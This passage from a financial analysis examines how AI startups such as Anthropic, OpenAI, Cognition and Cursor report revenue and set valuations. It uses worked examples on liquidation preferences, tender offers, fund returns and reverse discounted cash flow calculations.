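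The prospectus makes the smaller estimate easier to believe. If half of Anthropic's sales go through partners, a reduction of 6% to 10% means the partners keep 12% to 20% of what those customers pay. Dresser's figure would be right only if they kept about half. Dresser also works for a competitor, although Axios's source may have had reasons to favour Anthropic.

Gross booking can make a company look more profitable as well as larger. Anthropic counts its partners' share of sales as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so that share doesn't reduce gross margin. If a partner keeps $15 of a $100 sale and the computing costs $40, gross margin is 60% when the company books the full $100 as revenue (gross booking) and 53% when it books only the remaining $85 (net booking).

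The choice between booking revenue gross or net can matter far more for companies that sell coding tools. Kothari says many of them buy model usage from OpenAI or Anthropic and resell it at a markup of around 20%. On $100 of model usage, such a company would report revenue of $120 if it booked the sale gross and $20 if net. A valuation of 20 times gross revenue would be 120 times net revenue.

### Investors who are also customers

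The chipmaker Nvidia invested in Cognition's September 2026 round and is also one of its named customers. Dina reports that Nvidia uses Cognition's coding agent, Devin, in chip design and has committed more than $40 billion to stakes in AI companies this year. Dina considers such arrangements proper but says they make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of a company's revenue.

An investor might buy a startup's product partly to support the value of its shares in the startup. At 53 times revenue, each extra $10 million of yearly sales would add $530 million to Cognition's valuation. An investor that spent that $10 million and owned more than about 1.9% of the company would gain more on paper than it spent.

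Nvidia probably has too small a stake in Cognition to profit from buying Devin just to raise the value of its shares. Cognition sold about 4% of its shares in the September round to at least nine buyers, including Nvidia, which did not lead the round. If Nvidia owned 0.5%, spending $10 million on Devin would raise the value of its shares by less than $3 million. Nvidia also has thousands of engineers, so it has obvious uses for a coding agent.

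Because Nvidia is both an investor in Cognition and a customer, its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a buyer with no stake, though its two roles aren't evidence that Cognition's revenue is artificial. How much weaker depends on what Nvidia pays, which isn't public. If Nvidia supplied one percent of Cognition's September run rate, or about $9 million a year, losing that revenue would hardly affect the valuation. If investors as a group supplied a third of revenue, the valuation would be much less secure.

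The ties are closer at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, resell its models and provide much of its computing power. Money they invest can therefore return to them as payment for computing. That adds to their revenue, but Anthropic's own revenue still has to come from customers.

### Run rates compared with filed accounts

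Readers can compare the revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus with the run rates the company had been publishing for more than a year, which is rarely possible for a startup. US rules require an audit of the full-year figures in a prospectus, but not of the quarterly ones.

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about half as much, which is consistent with rapid growth during the year.

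A fairer test compares the run rates with the revenue that Anthropic recognised around the same time. Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026 and one of more than $30 billion on 6 April. If revenue grew steadily between those announcements, the first quarter should have brought in about $3.9 billion, but the figure in the prospectus is $4.7 billion. In late May, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month (Willison, 2026). Three months at that pace would bring in $11.75 billion, which is less than 2% more than the $11.56 billion recognised for April to June.

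Before the filing, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's reporting would survive an audit by a major accounting firm. Anthropic's run rates have held up better than he suggested. Comparing them with its recognised revenue doesn't settle the argument over cloud sales, however, because both are gross figures.

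Even an accurate run rate can give a very different multiple from past sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which Peterson (2026) calculates in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* was at most about 20.5 times run-rate revenue. The valuation was 108 times recognised revenue for the 12 months to March, which was about $8.9 billion. The run rate was the better guide to later revenue, since Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

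Anthropic's announced revenue figures may be unusually reliable. The company was preparing to list its shares and knew that investors would soon compare its announcements with its accounts. Its sales also grew so fast that any yearly projection looked low within months, whereas a company whose sales settled at a lower level after one exceptional month would never reach the run rate it had announced.

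Cursor's figures have not had the same test. Its sales are now part of SpaceX's AI revenue, which also includes computing leases and the Grok chatbot and reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. The takeover closed in August, so the quarter includes only one to two months of Cursor's sales. At a run rate of $4 billion, that would be roughly $330 million to $670 million, too small a share of the total to confirm or contradict the run rate. Cognition is still private and does not have to reconcile its run rate with recognised revenue in a public filing.

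## Who owns the headline value, and when can they turn it into cash?

A startup's headline valuation values every share at the price of the newest ones, even shares with weaker rights. Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares, or options to buy them, while venture investors hold preferred shares, which carry extra protections. Each funding round usually creates a new class of preferred shares with its own terms, and the average company that Gornall and Strebulaev studied had eight share classes in all. Because investors pay partly for the rights attached to the newest class, the headline valuation exceeds the combined value of all the shares.

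The total also includes shares that nobody owns yet. Startups set aside a pool of options for future employees, and a post-money valuation normally counts the whole pool.

### The rights of preferred shareholders

The most important right is the liquidation preference, which entitles preferred shareholders to a set sum before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale or winding-up. The sum is usually what the investor paid, which is called a 1x preference. A 2x preference entitles the investor to twice that.

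Investors can also convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones, and they do so when a sale is large enough to make conversion worth more than the preference. If a company has only one class of preferred shares, their payout from a sale is

payout = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and min(I, X)

where I is the amount they invested, P is the post-money valuation and X is the sale price. Investors who put in $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion get their $100 million back from any sale between $100 million and $1 billion. Above $1 billion they convert and take 10% of the price. Some investors have participating shares, which pay the preference and then a share of the remaining money as well.

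Seniority determines who gets paid first when a sale doesn't raise enough to cover every investor's liquidation preference. Investors from different rounds may rank equally, or the newest may rank ahead of the rest.

In a public listing, preferred shares usually convert automatically into ordinary shares and lose their preference. Some investors negotiate the right to refuse conversion if the listing price is too low. Others get an IPO ratchet, which guarantees a minimum return at the listing by giving them extra shares.

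### A sale at half the last valuation

Elm is a hypothetical company with 100 million shares. Its newest investors paid $200 million for 20 million shares, or $10 each, which gives Elm a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Early investors had paid $50 million for another 20 million shares. Founders and employees hold the other 60 million, worth $600 million at the headline price. A buyer then pays $500 million in cash for the whole company.

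| Terms of the newest shares | Newest investors | Early investors | Founders and employees | Per employee share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as all other shares | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million | $5.00 |
| 1x preference | $200 million | $75 million | $225 million | $3.75 |
| 1x preference with participation | $260 million | $60 million | $180 million | $3.00 |
| 2x preference | $400 million | $50 million | $50 million | $0.83 |

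In the last three rows, the early investors have an ordinary 1x preference that ranks equally with the newest investors' claim. Under the standard terms in the second row, the newest investors would get only about $100 million by converting, so they take their $200 million back. The early investors convert because their share of the remaining $300 million is worth more than the $50 million they paid. Employees receive 62.5% less than the headline price, although the company sold for only 50% less.

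A $500 million sale covers every preference, so seniority makes no difference, but it would matter in a $200 million sale. If both groups of investors had 1x preferences of equal rank, the newest would get $160 million and the early ones $40 million. If the newest investors ranked first, they would take all $200 million. Employees would get nothing in either case.

Suppose Elm instead went public at a value of $500 million. With automatic conversion, every share would be worth $5, and the newest investors would lose half their money. With a ratchet that guaranteed their $200 million, they would receive about 33 million extra shares, and everyone else's shares would be worth only $3.75 each, the same as in the sale.

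Employees lose less to standard preferences when investors have put in little money relative to the company's value. If someone bought Cognition for $39 billion, half its December valuation, investors from its last two rounds would get back about $5 billion under standard terms. That would leave $34 billion for everyone else, whose shares would be worth about 53% less than the headline price. Elm's employees fare far worse because its newest investors supplied a fifth of its headline value.

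### How far do headline valuations exceed fair value?

Gornall and Strebulaev found an average overstatement of 48% across 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. With help from lawyers and law students, they read the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out what each class of shares receives. They then worked backwards from the price of the newest shares to estimate each company's value.

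Gornall and Strebulaev use a method from option pricing. They assume that a company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, until the company is sold, lists or fails, which happens after four years on average. For any starting value, they can calculate what the newest shares would pay in each possible outcome, discount those payouts and average them. The company's fair value is the starting value at which this average equals what the newest investors paid. They can then use that value to work out what every other class of shares is worth.

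How far a headline valuation exceeds fair value depends heavily on the terms of the deal. In one test case, a company that had earlier raised $50 million raises another $100 million on standard terms, at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Its fair value works out to $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% above that.

| Change to the standard case | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
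| No unissued options in the share count | 23% |
| Newest investors rank first | 36% |
| Newest investors participate, without a cap | 53% |
| Ratchet guarantees their money back at a listing | 56% |
| 2x preference | 94% |

The real companies' headline valuations were 48% above fair value on average. At that rate, a company with a headline valuation of $1.48 billion would be worth $1 billion. In the published version of Gornall and Strebulaev's study, 14 of the 135 companies had headline valuations more than double their fair value, and 65 fell below $1 billion once revalued. The most recent share price overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56% on average.

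The payments company Square is the study's main example. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Those investors would be paid first if the company was sold and were guaranteed at least $18.56 a share if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev put the fair value of the whole company at $2.2 billion. When Square listed a year later at $9 a share, the guarantee gave the October investors $93 million of extra shares. They made 20% on paper even though the listing price was 42% below what they had paid. Employees who had received options to buy shares at $9.11 might have expected to gain more than $6 a share based on the headline price, but the $9 listing price was less than they would have had to pay.

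A company's headline valuation can even rise while its fair value falls. In 2008, after failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back in a sale. Its headline valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since investors may demand such terms in a bad year.

These estimates depend on the model, though the standard case stays between 26% and 31% for any volatility from 50% to 130%. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the newest shares were priced correctly, so the 48% measures only the error from treating all shares alike. If investors in a boom overpaid for the newest shares, the companies were worth even less.

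Researchers also disagree about the cause of the overstatement. In *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation*, a chapter drafted in 2015, the legal scholar Bartlett disputes the popular idea that founders get a high headline valuation by offering investors special protections. He argues that this is usually a bad bargain for founders, who would expect to receive more by accepting a lower valuation on ordinary terms. Bartlett still considers headline valuations unreliable, because investors routinely price preferred shares as if they were ordinary ones. Gornall and Strebulaev's test case supports him on that point, as most of the average overstatement appears even with standard terms.

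Later writers have mostly applied the finding. Vasconcelos and Strebulaev (2022) expected that as highly valued companies stayed private for longer, more legal disputes would depend on such valuations. Peterson cites the study as a reason not to treat the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic as the value of their businesses, and notes that SoftBank received preferred shares for its $30 billion investment in OpenAI this year.

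### Do today's AI rounds carry these terms?

Most funding rounds now have plain terms. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 venture financings the law firm handled that quarter, 41% of them AI deals. Of the 162, 97.5% had a 1x liquidation preference and 98.1% had no participation. A year earlier, JD Supra's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* (2025) reported preferences above 1x in under 4% of deals. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) found that the newest investors ranked ahead of earlier investors in 16% of later-stage rounds in the first half of 2026, a share that has been falling since 2022.

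In the most competitive AI rounds, founders have more bargaining power than investors. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes deals in which investors can block a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. Goodwin stresses that such terms appear only in a small part of the market.

Not all deals have plain terms. OpenAI's separate Deployment Company, valued at $14 billion, guarantees its investors a minimum return, according to Smalera (2026), who writes for the share marketplace Augment. Cooley also found that a record 11.1% of deals had pay-to-play clauses, under which existing investors lose some rights if they skip a later round.

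The terms behind the most extreme overstatements are therefore rare at present, but the 1x preference is nearly universal. The overstatement it causes varies between companies, so it would be wrong to take 30% off every AI valuation. Gornall and Strebulaev found that a smaller round overstates value more, because a small claim is very likely to be repaid in a sale. When they cut the round in their test case from $100 million to $10 million, the overstatement rose from 30% to 44%. A company as large as Cognition is more likely to end in a listing, where the preference normally disappears. In their model, the chance of a listing is 65% for a company leaving private ownership at $1 billion and 75% at $10 billion.

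Investors may not keep accepting plain terms in a downturn. Wilson Sonsini found participation in 38% of rounds at a reduced valuation in 2023, compared with 3% of all preferred-share rounds in early 2026. A startup that needs money in a downturn may have to agree to pay new investors before its employees and earlier backers, just when a low sale price becomes more likely.

### Rounds with two prices

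Some AI startups have sold shares at two prices in essentially one round. Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that the venture firm Benchmark had invested first, at a valuation of $250 million. Other investors bought in days later at more than four times that valuation.

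Aaru, which simulates customers for market research, did something similar. Temkin reports in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices* that Aaru's lead investor, Redpoint, invested most of its money at a $450 million valuation. Redpoint invested the rest at a $1 billion valuation, the same one at which other investors bought in, and Aaru could then call itself a unicorn.

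If a lead investor puts in $40 million at a $450 million valuation and $10 million at a $1 billion valuation, it owns about 9.9% of the company, ignoring dilution. It has paid an average valuation of about $506 million. At the $1 billion headline valuation, the stake it bought for $50 million is worth about $99 million, although the business may not have changed.

Estimates of how common this is vary. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step* cites Carta's count of 20 such deals in six to twelve months. Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures told Newcomer that they made up about a quarter of the deals he had recently seen, and six other early-stage investors gave similar accounts. Twenty deals would be a quarter of only 80 rounds, and startups close far more than that in six to twelve months, so the practice is probably concentrated in the AI deals that several well-known firms want to lead. Shaun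 Maguire of Sequoia called the practice rare after a startup founder accused the firm of deceptive two-price rounds.

Defenders say a famous investor deserves a discount because its name helps a young company. Foley & Lardner points out that a higher second price can also be fair if something important happens between the two closings, such as a large new contract. But a gap of a few days leaves little time for that. EquityZen, a marketplace for private shares, warns that employees may receive options priced off the inflated headline value, which reduces what they can gain later.

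### Company-run share sales

The simplest way for employees to get cash before a takeover or listing is a tender offer, which is a share sale organised by the company. The company sets a price, decides who may sell and how much, and finds buyers or buys the shares itself. Goodwin reports that some founders now negotiate for the funding documents to include future opportunities to sell.

OpenAI ran one of the largest such sales in October 2025. Smalera (2026) reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that more than 600 current and former employees took part and that about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the $6.6 billion total.

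In OpenAI's next sale, in August 2026, staff sold about $7 billion of shares. This time OpenAI bought them itself instead of bringing in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In September, investors led by Wellington and T. Rowe Price bought $300 million of shares in the voice company ElevenLabs from employees and earlier backers, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLab’s valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer* (2026).

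| Date | Company | Shares sold | Valuation | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | about $500 billion | 1.3% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | under $6 billion | $350 billion | under 1.7% |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |
| September 2026 | ElevenLabs | $300 million | $22 billion | 1.4% |

Smaller companies hold these sales too. Decagon, an AI company less than three years old, let more than 300 employees sell shares at a valuation of $4.5 billion in March 2026. PitchBook estimated that all American startup tender offers in 2025 totaled $18.4 billion, according to Augment. OpenAI's October sale alone would be more than a third of that. Carta recorded 396 tender offers on its platform that year, up 62%.

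These sales are in one respect better evidence for a headline valuation than a funding round is. Mint's *AI gold rush is breaking a taboo* (2026) reports that employees typically sell ordinary shares at the price of preferred ones, so the buyers pay full price without the protections that come with preferred shares. That suggests they expect the company to do well enough that they won't need those protections. But the evidence is limited because they bought less than 2% of each company. OpenAI's August sale is even weaker evidence, because the company had its own reasons to help its staff and no outside investor had to accept the price.

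Many employees have chosen not to sell. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned its offer at the same valuation as its February funding round, excluding the new money. Investors wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but employees offered less. By the next round, in May, the share price had risen about 2.4-fold. Insiders who keep their shares presumably expect them to rise further, although they may also be waiting for the listing or for a better tax position. Until they sell, their wealth remains on paper and depends on the same company as their jobs.

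### Secondary markets, takeovers and listings

Shareholders can also sell privately to another investor, often through a broker or an online marketplace, but the company may have the right to buy the shares first or to refuse the transfer. Minimum purchase sizes also limit who can buy. In September 2026 the minimum was about $25 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*.

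Prices on this secondary market differ sharply between companies. Augment's *The people closest to the numbers aren't selling*, which draws on PitchBook, reports that staff at the most valuable AI companies have turned down offers above the latest official valuation, while shares in most other startups sell at a discount. Part of such a discount can reflect the weaker rights of ordinary shares. Gornall and Strebulaev describe an older case in which EquityZen offered ordinary shares in the shopping site Wish at 20.6% below the price of its newest preferred shares, when Wish's headline valuation was $3.7 billion. If someone had bought Wish for $750 million, the preferred shareholders would have recovered their money and the ordinary shareholders would have received nothing.

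A takeover lets everyone sell at once, and liquidation preferences matter most then. In a cash deal, shareholders usually get most of their money when the deal closes, though the buyer may hold some back or make it conditional on employees staying. In an all-stock deal, such as SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, shareholders receive the buyer's shares and have to sell those to get cash.

A public listing eventually lets shareholders sell on an open market, but most existing shareholders can't sell on the first day. They have normally agreed to a lock-up, a period commonly of about six months in which they can't sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. If an employee's shares are worth $1 million at the listing and the price falls 40% before the lock-up ends, selling them then brings in $600,000 before tax. The price may also drop when the lock-up ends, because many people become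 free to sell at the same time.

### What venture funds have gained and what they have paid out

Venture funds report two kinds of gain to their investors, such as pension funds and university endowments. Distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) is the amount the fund has paid out divided by the amount its investors have put in. Residual value to paid-in capital (RVPI) is the estimated value of what the fund still owns divided by the amount investors have put in. Their sum is total value to paid-in capital (TVPI).

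Suppose a fund spent all $100 million of its investors' money on Cognition shares in May 2026. By December those shares would be worth about $276 million at the latest round's price. Before fees, the fund would report a TVPI of 2.76 and a DPI of zero. If Cognition then sold for a third of that round's valuation, the fund would return about $92 million, and its investors would lose about $8 million.

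Most of a young fund's reported gain is unrealised, so any error in the headline valuations also distorts the gain. Gornall and Strebulaev concluded from conversations with several large investors in venture funds that many funds value their holdings at the price of the latest round. Mutual funds do much the same. Legg Mason, for example, raised the value of its older shares in the software company AppDynamics to the price of a new class, although only the new class came with a 20% bonus if the listing went poorly. Fund managers do not necessarily believe these prices. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 91% of venture investors said unicorns were overvalued.

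A high DPI is better evidence of durable value, but it doesn't always mean that investors received cash. A fund may give them listed shares instead, which it normally counts as a distribution at that day's market price. The investors then bear any later fall in the share price.

Funds generally report these ratios for their whole portfolio, so even an investor who receives them can't easily separate AI companies' payouts from the rest. According to Cooley, the third-quarter 2026 *Venture Monitor* from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association described liquidity as a continuing challenge for the venture industry. AI companies received 82.7% of the money invested in American venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, so the industry's future payouts depend heavily on them.

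Shareholders in the two largest AI developers had turned little of their gains into cash before either company listed. Based on the funding rounds that Peterson lists, and excluding the new money in each round, OpenAI's existing shares gained about $430 billion between March 2025 and March 2026, and Anthropic's gained almost $690 billion between September 2025 and May 2026. By June 2026, staff at the two companies had sold about $14 billion of shares over five years, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*. OpenAI's August sale brings the total to about $21 billion, less than 2% of the combined paper gain. Nearly all of that money went to employees, so the pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds received little of it.

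## What growth and profit would justify these prices?

A discounted cash flow valuation, which adds up future cash at its value today, starts from a forecast of free cash flow. Free cash flow is the revenue left after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and the money tied up in day-to-day operations.

Suppose an invented company, Fir, will produce free cash flow of $10 million next year, $20 million in the second year and $30 million in the third. Cash flow will then grow 2% a year forever. Investors want a return of 15% a year.

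| Period | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 million | $8.7 million |
| Year 2 | $20 million | $15.1 million |
| Year 3 | $30 million | $19.7 million |
| All later years | worth $235 million in year 3 | $154.8 million |
| Total | | $198 million |

The $235 million comes from a standard formula for cash that grows steadily forever. It divides the next year's cash, $30.6 million, by the required return minus the growth rate (0.15 − 0.02). More than three quarters of Fir's value comes from the years after the detailed forecast ends.

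The same arithmetic can start with a price and work out the cash flows needed to justify it. If investors pay $400 million for Fir, its cash flows have to be about twice as large as in the table for them to earn their 15%. This method produces a list of conditions without requiring a prediction of a young company's future, and anyone can then judge whether those conditions are believable.

### From a price to the revenue it requires

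Peterson uses this reverse method to find the yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their valuations. He solves the following equation for R_T:

λP = Σ [R₀ × (R_T ÷ R₀)^(t/T) × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

The sum runs from year 1 to year T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Post-money valuation | the announced figure |
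| λ | Part of the valuation that the business itself must justify | 1 (all of it) |
| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | the latest run rate |
| R_T | Yearly revenue in the final forecast year | the unknown |
| T, t | Length of the forecast, and the number of each year in it | T = 10 |
| m_t | Free cash flow as a share of revenue in year t, or cash margin | rises in a straight line from −10% at the start to 25% in year ten |
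| r | Return that investors require, or discount rate | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after the forecast ends | 2% |
| q | Part of the value after year T that the analyst counts | 1 (all of it) |

The expression in the first square brackets is a year's revenue multiplied by that year's cash margin, then discounted. Revenue grows at the same percentage rate every year. The last term is the steady-growth formula from the Fir example, discounted back from year T.

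An analyst can set λ below 1 if the headline valuation overstates the total value of the shares, as Gornall and Strebulaev found it usually does, or if part of the price pays for cash the company holds. The analyst can also set q below 1 to allow for the risk that competitors erode the company's profits after year ten.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 was 35.5 times its run-rate revenue of about $24 billion. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was at most about 20.5 times its run rate. To justify these valuations in Peterson's reference case, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year to reach $1.32 trillion in year ten, when it would produce about $330 billion in free cash flow. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 41% a year to reach $1.47 trillion, with free cash flow of about $367 billion.

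The requirement changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | OpenAI's year-ten revenue | Anthropic's year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Final cash margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
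| Business must justify only 75% of the price | $982 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Half the value after year ten | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

An investor who accepts a 10% return and expects a 40% margin therefore needs only about a quarter of the revenue in the reference case. Required growth falls to 31% a year for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic. The discount rate matters more than the margin because most of the cash arrives late. A dollar received in ten years is worth 25 cents today at a 15% discount rate and 39 cents at 10%.

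About three quarters of the value in the reference case comes from cash flows after year ten. An investor who expects the growth but doubts the profits will last therefore has good reason to reject the price. Counting only half of that later value raises the required revenue by about 63%, much more than several more years of early losses would.

To test whether the margins are believable, Peterson compares them with those of two established companies. ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment. Accenture, a consulting firm, turned 15.6% into cash. But both pay staff partly in shares, which costs existing owners something even though no cash leaves the company. Counting that pay as an expense lowers the figures to 19.7% and 12.6%, which makes the 40% margin about twice that of ServiceNow, a successful software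 company.

The starting margin of −10% is also generous to OpenAI. Its operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Nusca (2026) in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. In the reference case, OpenAI generates $14.6 billion of cash over the first five years, but it reportedly told investors to expect a deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. When Peterson spreads that deficit over the first five years, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

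Subscriptions would supply only a small part of such revenue. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI about $53 billion a year. In the reference case, customers who pay by usage would have to supply almost all of the remaining $1.27 trillion. He suggests investors may also be counting on other income, such as advertising, royalties on drugs discovered with AI, or stakes in companies that use the models. Few of these arrangements have public financial terms, so outsiders can't yet estimate how much they would add.

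But both companies may grow much faster at first than the formula assumes. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. At 41% a year, Anthropic's revenue would be only about $97 billion by the middle of that year. If it meets its forecast, it will then need to grow about 29% a year to reach $1.47 trillion in 2036.

### Cognition and Cursor

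Peterson doesn't estimate the value of companies that specialise in coding tools, but his formula works for them too. The next table applies his reference assumptions to Cognition's September 2026 valuation of $48 billion, starting from run-rate revenue of $0.9 billion. Revenue has to grow 56% a year for the values in the last column to add up to $48 billion.

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
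|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 billion | −6.5% | −$0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 5 | $8.2 billion | 7.5% | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 10 | $75.4 billion | 25% | $18.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| All ten years | | | | $11.5 billion |
| After year ten | | | | $36.5 billion |

The same calculation gives the requirements for Cognition's December valuation and for SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. The last two columns use the more favourable combination of a 10% discount rate and a 40% final margin.

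| Price | Starting run rate | Year-ten revenue, reference case | Yearly growth | Year-ten revenue, favourable case | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, $48 billion | $0.9 billion | $75 billion | 56% | $20 billion | 36% |
| Cognition, $78 billion | $1.4 billion | $123 billion | 56% | $32 billion | 37% |
| Cursor, $60 billion | $4 billion | $90 billion | 37% | $24 billion | 19% |

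In the reference case, a company needs year-ten revenue of roughly one and a half times its price today, almost regardless of its present sales. Using the $2 billion run rate for Cursor that Granda reported in April raises the year-ten revenue needed to justify SpaceX's price from $90 billion to $93 billion, but it raises the growth needed from 37% to 47% a year. A high revenue multiple therefore mainly means that a company has further to grow in the same ten years.

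Slower growth would justify a much lower price. If Cognition's revenue grew 40% a year for ten years, which very few companies have managed, the company would be worth about $27 billion today under the reference assumptions, or about a third of its December price of $78 billion. Investors who paid that price would not necessarily lose money in that case, but they would earn much less than 15% a year.

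However, growth doesn't have to be steady. If Cognition's revenue tripled in the next year and doubled the year after, it would reach $8.4 billion, and 40% annual growth for the following eight years would take it to $123 billion. Cursor forecasts more than $6 billion by the end of 2026, which would put it ahead of the about $4.7 billion on its steady-growth path.

Reaching the required margins may be harder. Cursor had only just begun to earn a gross profit by April 2026, according to Sacra. In the reference case, it eventually has to keep 25 cents of every dollar of revenue after all costs.

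Prices for coding work may also fall as the tools improve. Cognition says the number of Devin's code changes that customers accepted each day rose 95% between the September and December rounds. Run-rate revenue rose about 56%, so revenue per accepted change fell by about a fifth. Part of the fall may reflect smaller changes or a different mix of customers. If revenue per change fell by a fifth every year, Devin's output would have to almost double each year for revenue to grow 56%. Peterson gives a more extreme example from the cloud platform Vercel, where customers' use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that use at published prices rose only about 15%.

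### Software budgets and programmers' pay

To justify valuations of $78 billion and $60 billion, Cognition and Cursor together need about $213 billion of yearly revenue in year ten in the reference case, or $56 billion in the favourable one. Suppose the world has 30 million professional programmers who cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total, and that customers spend about the same amount on software. These round figures are assumptions, but they are good enough to show whether the required revenue is absurd.

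| | Reference case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Combined year-ten revenue | $213 billion | $56 billion |
| Share of $1.5 trillion | 14% | 4% |
| Revenue per programmer, per year | $7,100 | $1,900 |
| Revenue per programmer, per month | $590 | $155 |

The required revenue is conceivable. An employer could reasonably pay $7,100 a year for a tool that raised the productivity of a programmer paid $50,000 by more than 14%. If the tool could do whole tasks alone, the employer might compare its price with a salary rather than with the price of other software. The market will probably also be larger in ten years. If spending on programmers grew 5% a year, it would reach $2.4 trillion by then, and the required $213 billion would be about 9% of it.

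But Cognition and Cursor would have to share this market with many others, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. If the two together had a quarter of it, customers would be spending about $850 billion a year on coding tools, more than half of what the example assumes employers now pay programmers.

Some of this money would count towards more than one company's valuation, because a coding company that buys access to models passes part of each sale on to the model developer. If Cognition collected $123 billion a year from customers and spent 30% of it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, about $37 billion of it would also count towards the revenue that those two companies need.

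Peterson allows for this by counting each customer's spending once. He assumes three possible totals for world spending on AI software and services in 2036, including work done entirely by AI, and calculates the share OpenAI and Anthropic would have to receive.

| Assumed yearly spending in 2036 | Share needed, reference case | Share needed, favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
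| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

A share above 100% means the assumed market is too small to justify the two prices. In a $2 trillion market, OpenAI and Anthropic could justify their valuations only if margins and the discount rate were close to the favourable case, and they would still need more than a third of all spending.

### Why uncertain growth can justify a higher price

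So far each calculation has used a single growth rate, but nobody knows how fast these companies will grow. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, showed that this uncertainty raises a company's fair price. Because growth compounds, growing faster than expected adds more value than falling short by the same amount takes away.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) illustrates the result with a share that pays a yearly dividend of $1, for investors who require a 10% return. The steady-growth formula from the Fir example gives its value:

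Certain growth of 5%: $1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $20

Even odds of 1% or 9%: half of $11.11 + half of $100 = $55.56

Expected growth is 5% in both cases, yet the uncertain share is worth nearly three times as much. Its price is also more volatile. If the chance of fast growth drops from 50% to 40%, its value falls to $46.67. As investors learn how fast companies are growing, the extra value from uncertainty tends to disappear and valuation multiples fall.

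Pastor and Veronesi use the same formula to answer critics who said internet companies needed impossible growth. With a required return of 20%, a price of 50 times the dividend is justified if investors are certain that dividends will grow 18% a year. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of 13.06% is enough.

That example depends heavily on the top of the range, where the dividend grows at 19.99% a year for ever. Growth rates above 19% make up only 7% of the possibilities but account for 62% of the value. No company can grow that fast for ever, so the simple formula exaggerates the effect.

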